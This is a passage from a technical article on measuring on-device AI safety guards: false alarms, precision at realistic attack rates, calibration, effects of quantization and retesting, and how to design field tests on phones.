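The detector's false alarm rate also depended on the kind of harmless session. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary ones and 38.7% of those designed to look suspicious. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% with only suspicious-looking ones. A test can therefore make a guard look worse than it would be on a phone if it is full of suspicious-looking harmless sessions, or better if it has none.

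### False alarms or misses?

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared six general language models and four dedicated guards on public tests of harmful content. Together, the tests have about 1,400 English items, roughly half of them harmful. The general models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and the guards had 7 to 9 billion, so all are large for a phone.

Among the general models, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones. Llama and another model both flagged a person's harmless description of coming out to their parents.

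All four guards had false alarm rates below the general models' average of 32.9%, but Llama Guard 3 8B missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma missed so many partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

Choosing between these failures requires a cost for each:

average cost = (1 − r) × false positive rate + r × c × miss rate

Here, c is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. When r is 5% and c is 1, OLMo has a lower average weighted error than Qwen2.5 32B (0.12 versus 0.18), even though it misses more than half of harmful items. When c is 10, the error is about 0.36 for OLMo and 0.22 for Qwen. A phone maker could accept more misses for rude messages than for bank transfers, but it would need a separate threshold for each.

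### Decision models on email

Email security has a strict limit on false alarms, because a wrongly flagged message disappears from someone's inbox. In October 2026, Abnormal compared 40 models on 1,985 artificial emails. The emails imitated attacks that its own systems had found difficult, as well as harmless messages that resembled attacks. Each model answered three questions:

1. Is this email an attack?
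2. Is it an attack, spam, unwanted bulk mail or safe?
3. If it is an attack, is it phishing, business email compromise, a scam, malware or reconnaissance?

Abnormal combined the results into an email score:

email score = 100 × average of (F1 for sorting mail, F1 for naming attacks, recall at 95% precision)

The first two parts average the F1 of each category, so a rare category such as malware counts as much as a common one. Large general models scored highest but were expensive. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 88.3 at its highest reasoning setting and cost $52 per thousand emails.

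The ranking changed when Abnormal required 99% precision. Every open model that Abnormal ran itself, including decider-2b, Laya and Strands Decider 2B, caught only a small fraction of attacks. OpenAI's Decisions API did much better, but the same underlying model fell far behind when Abnormal used it as an ordinary language model with little reasoning. The two versions had matched on average precision, which summarises performance over all thresholds.

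Abnormal trained an adapter for kev-4b, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, on 60,000 examples at a cost of about $200. This raised the model's recall at 99% precision from 7% to 66%, compared with 50% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest setting. The uncertainty ranges overlap (50% to 80% for kev-4b and 46% to 83% for Sonnet), so kev-4b may not be better. Its F1 for naming the type of attack, a task missing from the training data, fell from 68% to 37%.

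Abnormal calculated its 99% precision figure as if half of all emails were attacks. If 1 email in 200 were an attack, the same threshold would give a precision of about 33%.

### General decisions and sensitive data

On JevBench, a public test of decision models, Reini found that decider-2b answered 175 of 231 questions correctly, or 76%. It got all 48 easy questions right, 64 of the 72 standard ones and 63 of the 111 hard ones. With so few hard questions, its true accuracy on them could reasonably be anywhere from 47% to 66%. A phone guard might receive a larger share of hard questions if policy code already handled the easy ones with exact rules.

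Snowflake's test of sensitive data, in which decider-2b caught 61% of sensitive items, also had an unusual mix, with three-quarters of its 3,000 items sensitive. The table shows each model's precision in the test and what its precision would be if only 10% of items were sensitive, calculated from the published recall and false positive rates.

| Model | Precision, 75% sensitive | Precision, 10% sensitive |
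|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 49% |
| Jev | 94% | 38% |
| decider-2b | 91% | 27% |
| Laya | 82% | 14% |

The last column may be too pessimistic because Snowflake built some of the clean items to look sensitive.

Performance also depends on whether the model was trained on similar requests. In another Snowflake test, decider-2b correctly labeled 97% of a set of closely related banking requests. Its training data had included other requests from the same public collection, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform on a new subject.

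These are companies' own tests, and both Abnormal and Snowflake have a commercial interest in the subject. The models mostly ran on servers. The tests measure parts of a guard's job, such as recognising a phishing email or choosing a label, but don't show whether a guard would narrow a permission correctly or stop an injected tool call on a phone.

### New apps and new kinds of data

Phones regularly get new apps, which can give an assistant tools its guard has never encountered. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding tool names from two detectors they had already trained.

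| Detector | False positive rate, all tools familiar | False positive rate, all tools hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Formula using tool counts and behaviour | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Small network that reads the sequence of tools | 4.5% | 73.7% |

A simple fix for the network was to hide some tool names during training as well, which kept its false positive rate between 5% and 7% no matter how many tools were unfamiliar.

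Detectors failed more severely on data from a new source. The researchers trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of artificial sessions, and tested them on recorded sessions from another collection, AgentDojo. The AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing, even though one of the detectors had an AUC of 0.999 on AgentDrift. That detector had learned quirks of the artificial text, such as the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of harmless training sessions but fewer than 5% of attacked ones.

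AlignmentCheck did better on the recorded sessions. It consists of Meta's instructions for a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it had an AUC of 0.93 without any training on either collection. Its precision would still be only 9.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks. A model of that size also would not fit on a phone. All of these detectors reviewed finished sessions, so the study doesn't show how well they would stop an action before it happens.

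### How to test calibration

To test calibration, a developer collects requests already known to be risky or not, groups them by the probability of risk the guard gave, and counts the risky ones in each group. This table uses invented results for 1,000 requests.

| Average stated probability | Requests | Truly risky | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 24 | 3% | 2 points |
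| 35% | 80 | 20 | 25% | 10 points |
| 65% | 60 | 24 | 40% | 25 points |
| 95% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 25 points |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps in proportion to the number of requests in each group:

0.80 × 2 + 0.08 × 10 + 0.06 × 25 + 0.06 × 25 = 5.4 points

This guard's average error is only 5.4 points because most requests are in the lowest-risk group. When it gives a 95% chance of risk, it is right only 70% of the time, so if policy code blocks those requests, 30% of those blocks are mistakes. Developers should therefore check the error in the groups near each threshold rather than rely on the average.

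Models are often overconfident in published tests. In Hu's study, the general models' calibration errors ranged from about 13 to 37 points. Guards averaged 13 points on tests that didn't overlap with their training data. Hu also cites a 2025 audit by Liu and colleagues, who found overconfidence in nine guards across twelve tests. Even accurate guards can be overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard was among the best at classifying requests but made more mistakes with over 90% confidence than the paper's own guard.

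#### Correcting the probabilities

The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides a model's scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. With two options and a T of 3, a probability of 95% becomes 73%. Hu found that the best values of T for the general models were between 2.7 and 9.0, and that this correction reduced their calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It didn't change any verdicts, because dividing both scores by the same T doesn't change which is higher.

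Temperature scaling would not work well for the guard in the table. A temperature of 3 would bring its 95% predictions close to the observed 70%, but it would also raise its 5% predictions to 27%, when only 3% of those requests are risky. The developer would need a correction that also lowers every score by a fixed amount.

A correction based on a balanced test can also fail on a phone because risky requests are much rarer there. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If risky and harmless requests are otherwise similar to those in the test, the adjustment is:

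odds on the phone = odds in the test × (r ÷ (1 − r))

If 1 request in 200 is risky, a guard that was perfectly calibrated on the balanced test would be overconfident, and only about 4% of the requests it rated 90% likely to be risky would be. A 90% probability means odds of 9 to 1, and the lower share of risky requests reduces those odds to 9 × 0.005 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.045 to 1.

### When a guard needs a new test

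Quantization changes a model's scores slightly, which can reverse close decisions. A guard might score "safe" at 1.20 and "unsafe" at 1.00. If quantization lowers the first score by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.10, the scores become 1.05 and 1.10, and the guard's decision changes to "unsafe". *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that temperature scaling after quantization could improve the probabilities but didn't restore the original decisions.

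*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) recommends calibrating a model at the numerical precision that users will run. Its three general-purpose models lost 2.8 to 3.7 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers quantized them from 16 bits to 4. A general quality test may miss a loss of safety caused by quantization. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) describes quantized models that kept acceptable quality scores but became much worse at refusing harmful requests. Neither paper tested dedicated guards.

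Guards also need to be tested in each new language. Llama Guard raised more false alarms in French after compression than before, which an English test alone would have missed.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answers. Hu reworded the instructions for four general models on three tests. In 11 of the 12 cases, the model kept its tendency to mainly raise false alarms or mainly miss harm, but swapping the letters for "flag" and "don't flag" reversed that tendency in four cases. A developer who edits a decision model's question should therefore repeat the test and choose the threshold again. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, warn that people use the default 50% threshold without checking whether it suits their task.

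The requests used to choose a threshold should be separate from those used to test it. When Abnormal did this with emails, as an extra check on its trained model, precision was 98.6%, just below the 99% target.

### Testing the whole system on a phone

A realistic test would measure what happens to a user's tasks as well as whether each verdict is right. SAFESHIELD's 600-case test covers several linked decisions, but not permissions or tool calls. A fuller test could run the same tasks on the same phones in three ways:

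1. without a guard
2. with a guard that records its verdicts but doesn't act on them
3. with a guard whose verdicts policy code enforces

Comparing the first two shows how much time and energy the guard uses, and comparing the last two, how its decisions affect users.

The requests should come from both volunteers and staged attacks. Several weeks of volunteers' everyday requests, including reminders, photo searches and messages to family, would show how often the guard interrupts harmless work. But if 1 request in 200 is risky, even 10,000 everyday requests would include only about 50 risky ones, too few to measure recall precisely. Researchers would add staged attacks on test accounts, such as a file with hidden instructions, and combine the two sets of results using the precision formula.

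Measuring a low false positive rate also takes a lot of data. Five false alarms in 1,000 harmless requests suggest a rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could reasonably be between 0.2% and 1.2%. If a guard catches 90% of risky requests and 1 request in 200 is risky, its precision could be from 28% to 74%. Measuring the same 0.5% rate on 10,000 harmless requests would narrow the range for precision to 41% to 55%.

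| Measurement | What to record |
|---|---|
| Judgements | Whether danger, permissions, sensitivity and cloud use are each right, and whether the final action is |
| Delay | The time within which 95% of checks finish |
| Battery | Energy used for the same tasks with and without the guard |
| Heat | Temperature and speed during long sessions as well as on the first check |
| Overrides | How often users continue after a warning, and why |
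| Completed tasks | The share of tasks that finish correctly with and without the guard |

The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of checks finish, shows delays that an average can hide. A task that needs three checks has about a 14% chance of including at least one from the slowest 5%, if their delays are independent. Timing should start when the user sends the request and include loading the model if it isn't already in memory.

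Guard checks can slow down as a phone heats up. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, sustained work reduced a Galaxy S24 Ultra's speed by 15% and an iPhone's by 41.5%. A guard that only picks labels may slow the phone less, but tests should run it together with the main model because both heat the same phone.

Battery use is harder to measure than time. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* explains that an external power meter is accurate, but fitting one requires changes to the phone that affect how it heats up. Software estimates are easier to collect but can be wrong when the processor slows down. Researchers could use software estimates during everyday use and check them against a few phones with external meters. They should also count the energy that routing saves or adds. In one text-editing test, *EnerInfer* found that a phone drew more than 1.38 times as much power with a local model as with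 a cloud model, so a guard that keeps more requests local could affect the battery even if its own checks use little energy.

A user who overrides a warning may have recognised a false alarm or may have stopped reading warnings. A short question afterwards could help tell which. Overrides also don't capture risky requests that the guard let through without a warning, so the researchers should review a sample of the requests it allowed, with the volunteers' permission.

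### Why evidence from real use is scarce

When requests stay on the phone, a guard's developer can't directly observe its mistakes. For the same reason, HOL can't count how many people have stopped using HOLGuard, its president told Help Net Security.

Developers could get real examples from users who opt in to sharing them, such as by reporting false alarms, but these volunteers may differ from other users. They may also be least willing to share requests about health, money or relationships, where mistakes could matter most.

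Aggregate counts can cover more people without collecting any text. Suppose 10,000 phones each answer the question "Did the user override a warning this week?" Each phone sends the true answer with a probability of 75% and the opposite answer otherwise. A single reply is then weak evidence about its owner, but the developer can estimate the overall share:

true share = (share of "yes" replies − 0.25) ÷ 0.50

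If 35% of the replies are "yes", the estimate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The protection weakens if the same phone sends a reply every week with new random noise, so the developer should limit how many reports each phone sends.

Counts like these can show that an update doubled the number of overrides in Hindi, but not whether the warnings were wrong. They also leave out missed attacks that nobody noticed. Measuring those misses still requires staged attacks, which artificial examples can make more varied. Abnormal could base its emails on real cases, without copying anyone's details, because it already processes customers' mail. The developer of an on-device guard would first need volunteers to share or describe the cases the guard got wrong.
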